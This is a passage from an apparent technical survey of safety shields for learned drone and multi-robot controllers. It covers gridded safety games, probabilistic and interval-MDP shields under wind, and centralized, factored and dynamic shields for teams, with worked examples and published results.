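In still air a quadrotor moves the same way wherever it starts, and this symmetry lets the software compute the successors for one position and shift them to all the others. With 20 intervals per variable and 27 actions, this takes 216,000 computations instead of 1.7 billion, although the game must still cover all 64 million cells. *Symmetry-based Abstraction Algorithm for Accelerating Symbolic Control Synthesis* (2024) also uses symmetry during synthesis, and its method was faster overall despite the extra bookkeeping.

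Compressing a finished shield helps it fit on a small onboard computer. In *Uppaal Coshy*, Brorholt and colleagues computed a bouncing-ball shield with 1.43 million cells in 218 seconds. They then merged neighbouring cells that allowed the same actions, which took another 53 seconds and left 2,972 regions without changing the shield's behaviour.

### A menu of certified controllers

Another option is to avoid the grid by giving the policy only safe actions to choose from. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) gave a learned policy 81 feedback controllers for a quadcopter. Every 0.1 seconds, the policy picks one to fly the quadcopter along a reference path to a hover.

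The proof uses a single measure of error for the whole menu. Let z be a list of 14 numbers, containing the errors in position, velocity, acceleration and jerk along with the yaw angle and its rate. The measure is V(z) = zᵀPz, where P is a fixed positive definite matrix. If Aᵢ describes how the error evolves under controller i, the designers look for one P and one positive definite Q such that

AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ ≤ −Q for every i.

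Each controller then reduces V whenever the error is large compared with the demands of the reference path. For a suitable limit ρ, the set of states with V(z) ≤ ρ is forward invariant, so a drone that starts inside it never leaves. Switching between controllers changes neither z nor V, so this holds for any sequence of controllers, including one chosen at random during training.

The proof depends on the shared matrix. Tsai and colleagues' earlier paper, *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026), gave each controller its own matrix. A switch could then reduce one measure while raising another, so the individual certificates didn't cover switching. Even so, all 40 test flights of each policy ended safely. The later paper also tested a second menu of 81 controllers, each stable by itself, for which the same calculation found no valid shared matrix. This menu performed well in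 normal simulated flight, but with a sensing delay of 60 milliseconds only 2% of its flights were safe, compared with 100% for the certified menu. At 100 milliseconds, no policy stayed safe. The proof doesn't cover delays, and it also assumes an exact model and motors that never reach their limits.

The learned choice reduced hover error by about 18% compared with a fixed controller from the same menu. But "safe" here means staying within error limits around the reference path, so the certificate holds even if that path goes through a wall. The menu therefore replaces the tracking controller in the lower layer, where it lets a policy learn without losing the error bound, but a geofence shield must still check the path.

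### How large published models get

The largest aerial examples are complete controllers that reach a target while avoiding obstacles, but they use the same kind of abstraction as a shield. The DC-9 and firefighting cases below come from Weber and colleagues, the routing mission from *Approximately Optimal Controllers for Quantitative Two-Phase Reach-Avoid Problems on Nonlinear Systems* (2020), and the lander from *Flexible Computational Pipelines for Robust Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis*.

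| Task | State variables | Size and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Landing a DC-9 airliner | 3 | 122 MB, 321 seconds on one thread |
| Firefighting aeroplane | 4 | 141.7 million cells, 35 actions, up to 24 processors sharing 64 GB |
| Aeroplane visiting three sites | 4 | 52 GB, 3 hours |
| Lunar lander | 6 | 137 billion cells, 7 minutes to build the model and 70 to solve the game |

Storing the successors of every cell takes up much of the memory. Weber and colleagues' program can delete them when memory runs short and recompute them as needed, but this takes more time.

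The lander result is harder to carry over to shields than its size suggests. The lander's game was to reach a target, and the solver stopped after 20 passes with 344.6 million winning states, about 0.25% of the grid. Stopping early is harmless in that kind of game because each pass adds states from which success is already certain. A shield is computed from a safety game, in which each pass removes losing states. If the solver stops early, some of the remaining states may still be losing, so it has to run until there are no more states to remove.

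None of these grids covers a 10- or 12-variable quadrotor model without splitting it into smaller parts. A six-variable point model with 64 million cells is smaller than the firefighting case, but its position cells would be 10 metres wide on a 200-metre site. Half-metre cells require treating the axes separately, choosing better coordinates or covering a smaller area.

Two other approaches avoid gridding the drone's motion. Potok (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a shield that takes each waypoint proposed by a learned planner, computes every state a nine-variable drone model could reach on the way, and rejects the waypoint if any is unsafe. The shield handles detailed dynamics, but it checks one leg at a time and doesn't solve a game, so it can't rule out that the drone will later run out of safe waypoints. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields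 for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address this problem by using a logic solver to prove before deployment that a safe action will always exist. Their method works with continuous positions and commands, but its proof for rules with memory assumes deterministic motion, and their main test was on a ground robot.

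## Allowing for wind and other random disturbance

The safety games described so far treat the wind as an opponent that can make any move the model allows. This gives a strong guarantee, but a cautious bound on the wind can leave the drone with no safe action.

Suppose a drone inspects a fence that it must not cross. Cell 1 is next to the fence, cell 2 is one further away, and so on. In each step, the drone moves one cell away from the fence, holds or moves one cell closer, and then a gust may push it towards the fence. If gusts push it by at most one cell, it can stay safe forever from any starting cell. In cell 1 it must move away, in cell 2 it may move away or hold, and from cell 3 outwards it may make any of the three moves.

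With two-cell gusts, however, the winning region is empty, even if such gusts are rare and ten in a row practically never happen. A drone that always flies away from the fence still loses one cell per step if a two-cell gust hits it every time, so the opponent can force it over the fence from any distance.

The engineer could leave the strongest gusts out of the model, but the guarantee would then cover only flights without such gusts. If the model omits two-cell gusts and they occur in 1% of steps, the guarantee covers only 37% of 100-step flights. Some noise models put no limit on gust size. Reed and Lahijanian (2024) point out in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* that a system with unbounded noise has zero probability of staying in a bounded region forever. The engineer can instead give each gust a probability and bound the probability of a violation,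 usually over a finite time.

### Exact probabilities and intervals

A Markov decision process gives the exact probability P(s, a, s′) that action a takes the system from state s to state s′. In the fence example, suppose 90% of steps are calm, 9% bring a one-cell gust and 1% bring a two-cell gust. A drone in cell 1 that moves away from the fence then reaches cell 2 with probability 0.9, stays in cell 1 with probability 0.09 and ends up beyond the fence with probability 0.01.

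Engineers can estimate the probability of a disturbance by counting how often it occurs. If a wind log covers 1,000 steps and contains 10 two-cell gusts, the estimate is 0.01 per step, but ten events are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. To account for this uncertainty, an interval Markov decision process gives each possible transition a range of probabilities [l, u], with 0 < l ≤ u ≤ 1. It represents every ordinary Markov decision process whose probabilities lie within those ranges.

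Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute the ranges from a fixed set of recorded transitions, assuming that the engineer already knows which transitions are possible. Each range extends from the estimate in both directions by

η = √(ln(2/ε) / 2N).

Here N is the number of times that action was taken in that state in the data, and ε is the accepted chance that the range misses the true value. Dividing a total accepted chance of error among all transitions gives a confidence level for the whole model. For the wind log above, 99% confidence across the three kinds of step gives η ≈ 0.057, so two-cell gusts could occur in up to 6.7% of steps. With a log of 100,000 steps in the same proportions, this upper limit falls to 1.6%.

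A robust shield uses the most harmful probabilities within the ranges. Let Vₖ(s) be the lowest probability of a violation within k steps that the drone can achieve from state s. It is always 1 in states that break the rule. In the other states V₀ is 0, and

Vₖ₊₁(s) = min over actions a, max over allowed P, of Σ P(s, a, s′) Vₖ(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. With exact probabilities there is only one allowed P, so the maximum drops out. The calculation treats the gusts themselves as random and keeps the worst case for whatever the data leave uncertain.

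### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, built a shield from such risks. For each action α in a state, val(α) is the lowest probability of a violation that the system can still achieve after taking α. The smallest of these values in that state is optval. The shield permits α if

δ · val(α) ≤ optval,

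where the threshold δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. With δ = 0.05, an action may be up to 20 times as risky as the safest one. The safest action always passes, so the policy never runs out of choices.

The risks cover only the next 10 steps. Over an unlimited future, a violation was often certain whatever the agent did, so the risks would not have distinguished between actions. A short horizon also limits the build-up of modelling errors and the number of states to examine. Jansen and colleagues tried the shield in the video game Pac-Man, where they estimated the ghosts' behaviour by counting their moves. With one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With four ghosts in the largest maze, the agent won almost no games with or without the shield, because looking 10 steps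 ahead didn't stop the ghosts from encircling it.

For the drone at the fence, the risk over two steps is simple enough to calculate by hand. For example, moving away from cell 1 has a 1% risk of crossing on the first step. The drone also has a 9% chance of staying in cell 1 and facing the same 1% risk again, which brings the total to 1.09%. The table gives the risk of each action and whether a shield with δ = 0.05 allows it.

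| Cell | Move away | Hold | Move closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09%, permitted | 10.9%, permitted | 100%, blocked |
| 2 | 0.01%, permitted | 1.09%, blocked | 10.9%, blocked |
| 3 | 0, permitted | 0.01%, blocked | 1.09%, blocked |
| 4 | 0, permitted | 0, permitted | 0.01%, blocked |
| 5 or more | 0, permitted | 0, permitted | 0, permitted |

The shield permits a risk of 10.9% in cell 1 but blocks a risk of 0.01% in cell 3, because it only compares actions within the same state. Wherever the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has some risk, for any δ above 0. A longer horizon makes this worse. With 10 steps, the shield would forbid holding in cells 2 to 11, although a drone in cell 11 would be pushed over the fence only by ten two-cell gusts in a row, which have a probability of 10⁻²⁰.

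An absolute threshold avoids this. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that permits every action after which the system can stay safe for h steps with probability at least 1 − θ. If no action qualifies, the shield permits those whose probability of staying safe is within a small margin κ of the highest. With θ = 5% and h = 2, it permits the same actions as the safety game did for one-cell gusts. If the engineer has only the 1,000-step log and uses the worst case of 6.7%, the shield also blocks holding in cell 2.

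### Small risks over a long flight

If each decision carries an independent 0.001 risk of a violation, the chance of no violation over a flight of 1,000 decisions is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the risk for the flight is about 63%. At two decisions per second, 1,000 decisions take just over eight minutes. Keeping the risk for the whole flight below 1% requires a risk of about 0.00001 per decision.

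Gusts often last longer than one decision, so the risks of successive decisions may not be independent. If they aren't, the 63% is no longer exact, but the sum of the individual risks is still an upper limit on the risk of the flight.

The values in the shield's table can hide this accumulation, because they are calculated as if the drone will make the safest choices afterwards. Holding in cell 1 has a two-step risk of 10.9% only if the drone moves away in the next step. The relative shield above permits it to hold again, and a drone that tries to hold there for ten steps has a 65% probability of crossing the fence. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of permitted but bad choices can make a violation likely. They describe a stricter version based on the worst later choices, but it may permit no action.

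### A risk limit for the whole flight

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, look for a shield that keeps the total risk within a chosen limit and never interferes with a policy that already stays within it. An ordinary shield does both when the limit is zero. They prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model with only five states in which no shield can do both.

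The proof is easy to follow with a 50% limit on the probability of crossing the fence. Suppose that after take-off the wind is equally likely to blow from the north or the south. In either wind, the drone can land safely or take a shortcut that is certain to cross the fence. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one of the two winds meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always crosses. On any one flight, the shield observes only what the policy does in that flight's wind. If it permits the shortcut in both winds, it lets through the policy that always crosses, and if it blocks the shortcut in either wind, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

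Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. Their optimistic shield keeps a running total of the risk the policy has added by not choosing the safest action, weighting each decision by the probability of reaching that point in the flight. When another risky choice would push the total over the limit, the shield allows only the safest actions. This shield never blocks a policy that meets the limit, but it assumes safe behaviour in situations that did not arise, so it permits both shortcuts. The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour in those situations. This guarantees that the policy stays within the limit, but in their experiments the shield permitted no more than an ordinary zero-risk shield.

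A saturated shield lies between the two. It guarantees that risk stays within the limit, and permitting any further policy would break that guarantee. One such shield permits the shortcut in a north wind but never in a south wind. To approximate such a shield, the software starts from a zero-risk shield and goes through recorded decisions one by one, each with the history that led to it. It permits a decision only if the most dangerous policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. The order matters because early additions use up the available risk.

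The software can also do this online, adding the decisions from each flight before the next one starts. It must not add them during the flight, because it would then permit the north-wind shortcut on every north-wind flight and the south-wind shortcut on every south-wind flight, and the total risk would be 100%.

They tested these shields on two simulated drone-delivery grids with 1,859 and about 87,000 states. On the smaller grid, a policy trained without regard to safety had a 24% risk:

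| Shield | Limit | Resulting risk | Share of the policy's choices permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-risk | any | 0% | 20.7% |
| Built online | 5% | 4.9% | 25.4% |
| Built from recorded decisions | 5% | 5.0% | 25.9% |
| Built online | 20% | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from recorded decisions | 20% | 20.0% | 65.6% |

One variant of the relative shield caps the added risk instead of the ratio. At the 20% setting, it never intervened and left the risk at 24%. Because a risk-free option always existed in the test models, the original version blocked every risky choice, as it does in cell 3 of the fence example.

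The new shields handled at least 700 decisions per second and needed less than 500 MB of memory, but most took about 40,000 construction steps to approach their final permissiveness. The guarantee also assumes that the probabilities are known exactly, and they can't be determined exactly from a wind log.

### Flying through turbulence

Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, built an interval model for a simulated drone in turbulence. The drone's state has six variables, a position and a velocity along each axis, and they divided the possible states into 25,515 regions. Each action steers the drone towards the centre of a region, and is available only where the drone could reach that centre in still air from anywhere in its current region. The next state is therefore always that centre plus the wind disturbance,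 so one set of wind samples can serve the whole model.

They count how many samples land in each region and derive the range from the binomial distribution. For rare events, this gives much tighter ranges than the formula for η. With 10 gusts in 1,000 steps, for example, the upper limit falls from 6.7% to about 3.3%. However, they treat a region that no sample reaches as unreachable, so the model omits any gust that does not appear in the data.

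The result is a single controller, but a shield could use the same model. The task was to reach a goal within 64 steps without hitting an obstacle. The models had 9 to 24 million transitions, and each took one to eight minutes to build and solve. With 3,200 or more wind samples, the calculated lower bound on the probability of success was at least 75%. In strong turbulence, the controller took a longer route instead of a narrow passage.

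Badings and colleagues also built a model with single estimates in place of ranges and simulated 10,000 flights for each controller. The controllers from the interval models succeeded at least as often as calculated, while those from the single-estimate models succeeded much less often than calculated.

These simulations support the 75% figure more than the proof does. Each range has a confidence of 99%, but there are so many ranges that, by the paper's own formula, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 100%. In a satellite example, the error chance per range was set at only 7.86 × 10⁻⁹ to reach 95% confidence overall.

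If the drone's own dynamics are also unknown, the ranges have to cover the error in the learned model too. Reed and Lahijanian learn from recorded transitions how each action changes the state, using a statistical model that also bounds its prediction error. Their ranges include this error, the noise and the rounding to cells, and the shield removes actions that could exceed the risk limit. They prove that the result also holds for the continuous system and tested it on several systems, including a simulated spacecraft with six state variables. The proof requires bounded noise and a limit, supplied by the engineer, on how irregular the unknown dynamics can be.

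### When the wind differs from the model

All these ranges describe the wind during data collection. Badings and colleagues also assume that each disturbance is independent of the previous one and that their distribution never changes, but real gusts can last for several decisions. In the fence example, the probability of two consecutive two-cell gusts is 0.01% if gusts are independent, but 0.5% if each has a 50% chance of continuing into the next step. Adding the current wind strength to the state would capture this effect but make the model larger.

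Collecting more data beforehand doesn't help if the wind then changes. With 100,000 steps from calm weather, the upper limit on the rate of two-cell gusts is 1.6% of steps, well below the rate on a day when they make up 5%. On such a day, the shield would still permit actions based on the old risk estimates. A monitor could detect the change by counting these gusts. It would see about ten in 200 steps, whereas at a rate of 1.6% the chance of ten or more is below 1 in 500.

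An adaptive shield updates its model from new observations. Brorholt and colleagues re-estimate the ranges and recompute the shield after every 1,000 training episodes. Their default method moves both ends of each range towards the frequency in the new data, faster when the data conflict with the current ranges, but it loses the statistical guarantee. In a simulation with 1,665 states, an aircraft had to keep its vertical distance from another aircraft that changed altitude at random. The threshold was 5% over 100 steps, but the final policy broke the rule in 8.3% of episodes. The estimates were so uncertain that the shield mostly used its fallback.

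More frequent updates made the aircraft less safe. Recomputing every 250 episodes raised the figure to 12.9%, while recomputing every 2,000 lowered it to 7.0%. Caution about poorly known states can also lead the agent to choose a worse route, because a mediocre route it has often flown looks safer than a better one it has rarely tried. In another test, where the danger of one road appeared only later, a horizon of 75 steps or less led to violations in 40.1% of episodes, while 100 steps led to none.

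This method suits a simulator better than a real drone, because 5% of training actions are random and bypass the shield. It also assumes that the true probabilities stay fixed, so it learns an unknown wind but isn't designed to track one that changes.

Online shielding can respond faster because the onboard computer evaluates only the states that the drone could reach in the next few steps, and it can use the latest wind measurement. If that takes too long, the engineer can compute shields for several wind strengths before the flight and let the drone switch between them. The drone must switch to the strong-wind shield while it still has room to retreat. In cell 1, moving away has a risk of about 1% in the original wind, but if 10% of steps brought two-cell gusts, the risk would exceed 10% and the drone would have no better option.

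## One shield for the whole team

A shield for a single drone treats every other aircraft as an opponent, which is far too pessimistic for teammates. For example, suppose two robots, blue and orange, share a corridor of six cells, and each can move left, move right or stay. If blue's shield must allow for any move by orange, blue is not safe anywhere, because orange could chase it to the end of the corridor and run into it. If one shield controls both robots, they are safe whenever they start in different cells, because both can stay where they are.

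A centralized shield is one shield that reads the state of all the robots and checks their joint action, the combination of actions they take in one step. It is built the same way as a shield for one drone. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) explain in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that all the robots together count as one player in the safety game, whose moves are the joint actions. Wind and aircraft outside the team are still part of the environment.

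### Two robots in a corridor

ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use this corridor as their example. They describe the robots' positions with a single number d, which is blue's cell minus orange's, so d = −1 means that blue is directly to the left of orange. With each joint action written as (blue, orange), their rule is

G ¬( d = 0
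∨ (d = −1 ∧ ((stay, left) ∨ (right, left) ∨ (right, stay)))
∨ (d = 1 ∧ ((stay, right) ∨ (left, right) ∨ (left, stay))) )

The first line forbids the robots to share a cell. The second mainly handles (right, left), in which neighbouring robots try to swap cells. The swap takes d directly from −1 to 1, so a check for d = 0 would miss the head-on collision. The third line is the mirror image of the second.

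The formula lists no actions for d = −2, but solving the game covers that case. At d = −2 there is one empty cell between the robots, and (right, left) moves both robots into that cell, so the shield blocks that joint action and permits the other eight. At d = −1 it permits six of the nine, and when the robots are three or more cells apart it permits all nine.

Suppose d = −1 and the policies choose (stay, left), which would drive orange into blue. The shield replaces this with (stay, stay). ElSayed-Aly and colleagues apply two rules of minimal interference. The shield changes a joint action only if that action is unsafe, and it then changes as few robots' actions as possible, in this case only orange's.

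The second rule changes the actions of as few robots as possible, however drastic each change is. If the policies choose (right, left) at d = −1, stopping both robots changes two actions. Turning the orange robot around, which gives (right, right), changes only one, so the rule selects that option.

Checking joint actions also lets the shield permit moves that are safe only in combination. At d = −1, blue may move right if orange moves right too, but not if orange stays. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that splitting a central shield into one per robot requires breaking the safe joint actions down into independent permissions. Each robot's permitted actions must then be safe whatever the others pick from theirs, so some coordinated moves are no longer allowed.

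### How the game grows

A drone on a map of 10 by 10 cells, with three possible speeds along each of two axes, has 900 states. If it has five actions, each such drone added to the team multiplies the number of joint states by 900 and the number of joint actions by 5.

| Drones | Joint states | Joint actions | Memory for the shield | Joint states with relative positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 810,000 | 25 | 2.5 MB | 29,241 |
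| 3 | 729 million | 125 | 11.4 GB | 53.5 million |
| 4 | about 656 billion | 625 | 51 TB | 77.6 billion |

The memory column assumes one bit for each joint action in each joint state. If current methods can handle billions of states, as Könighofer and colleagues estimate, a shield is feasible for three of these drones but not for four. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) reports that traditional synthesis often fails beyond 10,000 states. By that measure even two drones are too many, although the study dealt with agents that can't observe their full state, which makes the problem harder.

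Using relative positions delays the model's growth. A collision depends on where the drones are relative to each other, so a model that covers only collisions can leave out their positions on the map. Two drones can occupy 10,000 pairs of cells on this map, but there are only 361 different offsets between them (19 along each axis). The last column of the table uses offsets and keeps each drone's own speeds. This makes the model 28 times smaller for two drones but only about 8 times smaller for four, because leaving out the team's place on the map is a one-time saving and each further drone still adds its own offset and speeds.

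A relative model can also work for several maps. Melcer and colleagues built one shield for two robots and used it on four maps, from 8 by 10 to 10 by 23 cells. But if the shield must also enforce a rule about absolute position, such as a geofence, it has to track where each drone is on the map, which brings back the 810,000 joint states.

Leaving out the map can also make a shield unsafe. Suppose orange is in cell 6, at the end of the corridor, and blue is in cell 5. If both move right, the wall stops orange and blue runs into orange. A model that tracks only d and ignores walls wrongly predicts that d stays at −1. A sound model without the map has to allow for a blocked move everywhere, so the shield must forbid (right, right) and (left, left) at d = −1, even in the middle of the corridor. Such errors are easy to make. Melcer and colleagues went through several versions of their abstractions,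 each with subtle but serious bugs, before getting them right.

If every pair of drones has its own shield, combining these shields can leave dead ends, as it can with geofences. For example, a drone between two others may be able to avoid each of them only by flying towards the other.

### Sizes and times in practice

In published attempts, synthesizing a central shield stops being feasible beyond two to four robots. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues built all their shields within two minutes, including central shields for two robots on the same four maps, but synthesis failed on those maps for more than two robots. *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2019) reports that central synthesis is intractable beyond four robots, even on a 5-by-5 grid.

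The table gives results from three other studies. The two relative-position models are from Melcer and colleagues. The charging station and the warehouse are from *Synthesis of Minimum-Cost Shields for Multi-agent Systems* (Bharadwaj, Bloem and colleagues, 2019). The cars are from *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024).

| Task | Robots under the shield | States in the game or shield | Time |
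|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions on a grid | 2 | 71,130 | about 5 minutes |
| The same with momentum | 2 | 170,348 | about 5 minutes |
| Sharing a charging station | 2 | 887 to 3,456 | 5 to 18 minutes |
| Drones in a warehouse | 3 | 41,544 to 750,000 | 1.8 to 3.7 hours |
| Cars following a lead car, short distances | 2 | not given | 78 minutes |
| The same with the full range of distances | 2 | not given | stopped after 12 hours, under 3% done |

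Computation time doesn't depend only on the number of states. The smaller warehouse game has a quarter as many states as the momentum model but took more than 20 times as long. The computers differed, and the warehouse shield also had to minimise a cost. The number of joint actions is another likely reason. Each warehouse drone chose among 17 trajectories, so three drones had 17³ = 4,913 joint actions, compared with 25 for the two robots with momentum.

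The game grows even faster if its states include each robot's planned moves. Raju and colleagues calculated that three robots on nine cells, with three planned moves each, give about 10⁸ states. Five robots on 100 cells, with five planned moves each, give about 10²⁵.

### Who should yield

In the corridor, (stay, left) at d = −1 has more than one smallest correction. The shield can stop orange or, if there is room behind blue, move blue out of the way instead. Both options change one robot's action, so the rule of changing as few robots' actions as possible doesn't decide between them.

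Bharadwaj and colleagues let the engineer decide by choosing a cost function for corrections. The simplest assigns a cost of 1 to any correction, however many robots it affects. Another adds 1 for each robot whose action changes, which matches the counting rule above. The engineer can also assign a higher cost to overruling certain robots, such as a drone carrying medicine.

The shield adds up these costs over a deviation period, which lasts from the first correction until the robots' own choices and the shield's output agree again. A minimum-cost shield keeps the worst-case total for the period as low as possible, which can change which robot yields. Suppose drone 1 is charging, drone 2 keeps trying to land on the same charger, and a correction costs 3 for drone 1 and 1 for drone 2. If drone 2 tries for five steps, holding it back costs 5. Moving drone 1 off the charger and making drone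 2 wait one step before it enters costs 3 + 1 = 4. A shield that compared costs only within the current step would keep holding drone 2 back. In a grid-world run by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the shield first blocked the second robot and then, one step later, moved the first off the charger, although overruling the first cost more.

If the robots could choose unsafe actions forever, the worst-case cost might have no limit. The method therefore assumes at most b unsafe joint actions in a row. If the robots exceed that number, the shield still enforces the safety rule, but its guarantee about cost no longer holds. Raising b from 2 to 5 in the warehouse increased the number of game states from 41,544 to 750,000. The method also ignores any errors after the current deviation period, so it suits robots that rarely make errors. Early in training, a learned policy may make them often, and it could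 easily choose unsafe actions more than five times in a row.

The warehouse had two rows of shelves with 12 pick-up points each, a drop-off point and a charging station. Three simulated drones flew between them. A human operator or planning software assigned the tasks, and the shield overwrote them where necessary before the drones received their trajectories. The shield had to keep the trajectories a minimum distance apart, allow only one drone at a time among the shelves, at the drop-off point or at the charger, and stop any drone from running out of power away from the charger. Corrections to the orange drone carried a higher penalty than corrections to the other two, so the shield changed the others' tasks where it could.

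With fixed costs, the same drone may have to yield every time. Bharadwaj and colleagues prevent this with a fair shield, which they define using minimal correcting sets. A minimal correcting set is a group of robots whose actions the shield can change to make the joint action safe, where no smaller part of the group would be enough. For (stay, left) in the corridor, with room behind blue, the sets are {blue} and {orange}. When a robot is in one set but not another, the shield can make the joint action safe without changing that robot's action. If this happens to a robot infinitely often, a fair shield must leave its action alone on infinitely many of those occasions.

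This definition is weak for a real flight. A shield could overrule blue a million times before it first overruled orange and still be fair, as long as it kept sparing blue now and then forever after. An engineer who wants drones to take turns within one delivery round needs a stricter rule, such as a limit on how many times in a row the shield may overrule the same drone. Fairness also makes the game larger, because the construction adds two yes-or-no flags per robot. These can multiply the number of states by 4 for each robot, or by 64 for three. Bharadwaj and colleagues give the synthesis method but timed only their minimum-cost shields.

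Neither kind of shield ensures that the robots reach their goals. If blue has to reach the right end of the corridor and orange the left end, the shield will keep them safe, but they will be stuck because they can't pass each other.

### What the robots must see, send and obey

The shield needs the state of every robot at the same moment. Relative positions may be enough if the shield only has to prevent collisions, but geofences require each drone's position on the map. The shield also needs velocities, though it can sometimes infer them. In the momentum model of Melcer and colleagues, the shield worked out relative velocity from successive relative positions. The robots don't have to sense each other if each can report its own state to the computer that runs the shield.

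At every step, all the robots must communicate before any of them moves. Each sends its state and proposed action, and the shield returns an approved action. For four drones that make two decisions per second, this takes 16 messages per second, and the slowest message delays the whole team. Pre-shielding doesn't remove the need to communicate, because robots that receive a list of safe joint actions still have to agree on one of them. Melcer and colleagues add that communication is also needed because the shield's state may depend on actions that the other robots can't observe, so a robot that kept its own copy of the shield could lose track of the shield's state.

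Every robot that counts as part of the player must carry out the shield's order in the same step. If orange moves when ordered to stay, it hits blue even though blue followed its own order. An engineer who can't guarantee that a robot will follow orders has to treat it as part of the environment and assume it will make the worst possible move, which in the corridor leaves blue with no safe position.

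The computation needed to build the shield grows exponentially with the number of robots, as does the memory needed to store it. Checking a joint action in flight takes only a lookup, so the computation before take-off limits team size. Larger teams therefore need a design in which no single game includes every robot, such as one that divides the airspace among several shields.

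## Dividing the shared space among several shields

A central shield for four drones has to cover every combination of their positions, including the many in which they are too far apart to collide. Factored shields skip most of those combinations because each shield covers only one part of the shared space and the robots currently in it. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues split the corridor from the previous section between shield A (cells 1 to 3) and shield B (cells 4 to 6). A robot changes shields when it crosses between cells 3 and 4.

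### Crossing a border

Suppose that blue is in cell 3 and chooses to stay, while orange is in cell 4 and chooses to move left into cell 3. At each step, the algorithm goes through three phases:

1. It assigns robots to shields. Blue is in A's region. Orange's move would cross the border, so the algorithm assigns orange to both shields and renames its action "leave" for B and "join" for A.
2. Each shield checks the joint action of its own robots, as a central shield would. A reads (stay, join), which would put both robots in cell 3, and replaces it with (stay, stay). B approves "leave".
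3. The algorithm reconciles the outputs. A robot may cross only if both of its requests survive. A has refused the "join", so the algorithm overrides B's approval and gives orange the default action, "stay".

If blue had moved left to cell 2 instead, A could have accepted orange, because A controls blue's move as well.

After the refusal, B still has a robot in cell 4 that it had cleared to leave. This is safe because the game used to compute B allows any departure to fail. If a third robot, green, asks to move from cell 5 to cell 4 while orange is leaving, B must hold green back until orange has gone. The same assumption prevents a head-on swap across the border. If blue requests cell 4 while orange requests cell 3, A refuses orange because blue may not get out, and B refuses blue for the same reason.

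This caution slows the robots down. A central shield would let orange and green move left together, but under factored shields green has to wait a step at a border. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues compared the two designs on four maps with two robots, using blocks of 3 by 3 cells for the factored shields. The robots never collided under either design, but they took 4% to 17% more steps to reach their targets under factored shields.

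### When a robot can't stay

"Stay" is a good default for a hovering quadrotor, which can hold its position until its battery runs low. A quadrotor flying at 6 m/s needs 4.5 metres to stop, given the braking of 4 m/s² assumed earlier. Its default therefore has to be "brake, then hover", and it must get its answer while it is still at least 4.5 metres from the border.

A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight. Aloor, Govada and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Decentralized Autonomous Traffic Management through Corridor Networks*, simulate aircraft with a minimum speed of 60 knots (31 m/s) and a maximum turn rate of 0.075 radians per second. The tightest circle they can fly is about 820 metres across, but the simulated corridors are only 200 metres wide, so an aircraft already in a corridor has no room to circle while it waits. The default for these aircraft has to be a holding circle, and the shield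 must keep the whole circle free.

### How many robots fit in one region

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also tested factored shields on four robots in two simulated navigation tasks. Their central shields could not handle that many robots. They rounded positions to 0.1 units and gave each factored shield a block of 5 by 5 positions. Over 20,000 training episodes, robots without shields collided about 207 times in the "cross" task and 14,419 times in the "antipodal" task. Robots with factored shields never collided in either task.

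The engineer has to fix the maximum number of robots in a region before computing its shield, because the game needs a complete list of joint actions. In a 5-by-5 block, each robot is in one of 25 cells or outside, and it has seven possible actions (four directions, "stay", "join" and "leave"). A limit of two robots gives 676 combinations of positions and 49 joint actions. A limit of four gives 456,976 combinations of positions and 2,401 joint actions. A central shield for four robots on a 10-by-10 map would have to cover 100 million combinations of positions.

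Factoring a shield by region can bring a significant gain even if each robot meets many others during a flight, as long as few of them are in the same region at the same time. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore goes too far in claiming that there is no significant gain unless "very few agents ever" interact. But the claim does hold where robots gather, such as at a depot. If the whole team may be in one region, that region's shield has nearly the same problem as a central one.

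A lower limit on the number of robots per region reduces computation, but robots then have to wait to enter a full region. If two neighbouring regions are full and each has a robot that needs to enter the other, both robots may wait forever, because neither region can accept a robot until one leaves. Smaller regions hold fewer robots but create more borders. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues chose their regions by hand, using what they knew about each task.

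### Shields that merge and split

The borders of dynamic shields change as the robots move. In *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023) start with one shield per robot, covering the states that the robot could reach in the next k steps. At each step, the software groups robots that are close together and gives each group one shield, which checks the group's joint action. When the robots move apart, the shield splits. The software also computes a new shield when the old one expires or a robot tries to leave the area that the shield covers.

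In the corridor, blue and orange would share a shield as they approached each other, so they could move left together from any pair of cells. On grid maps with four robots, neither dynamic nor factored shields allowed any collisions during training, but the robots needed fewer steps with dynamic shields.

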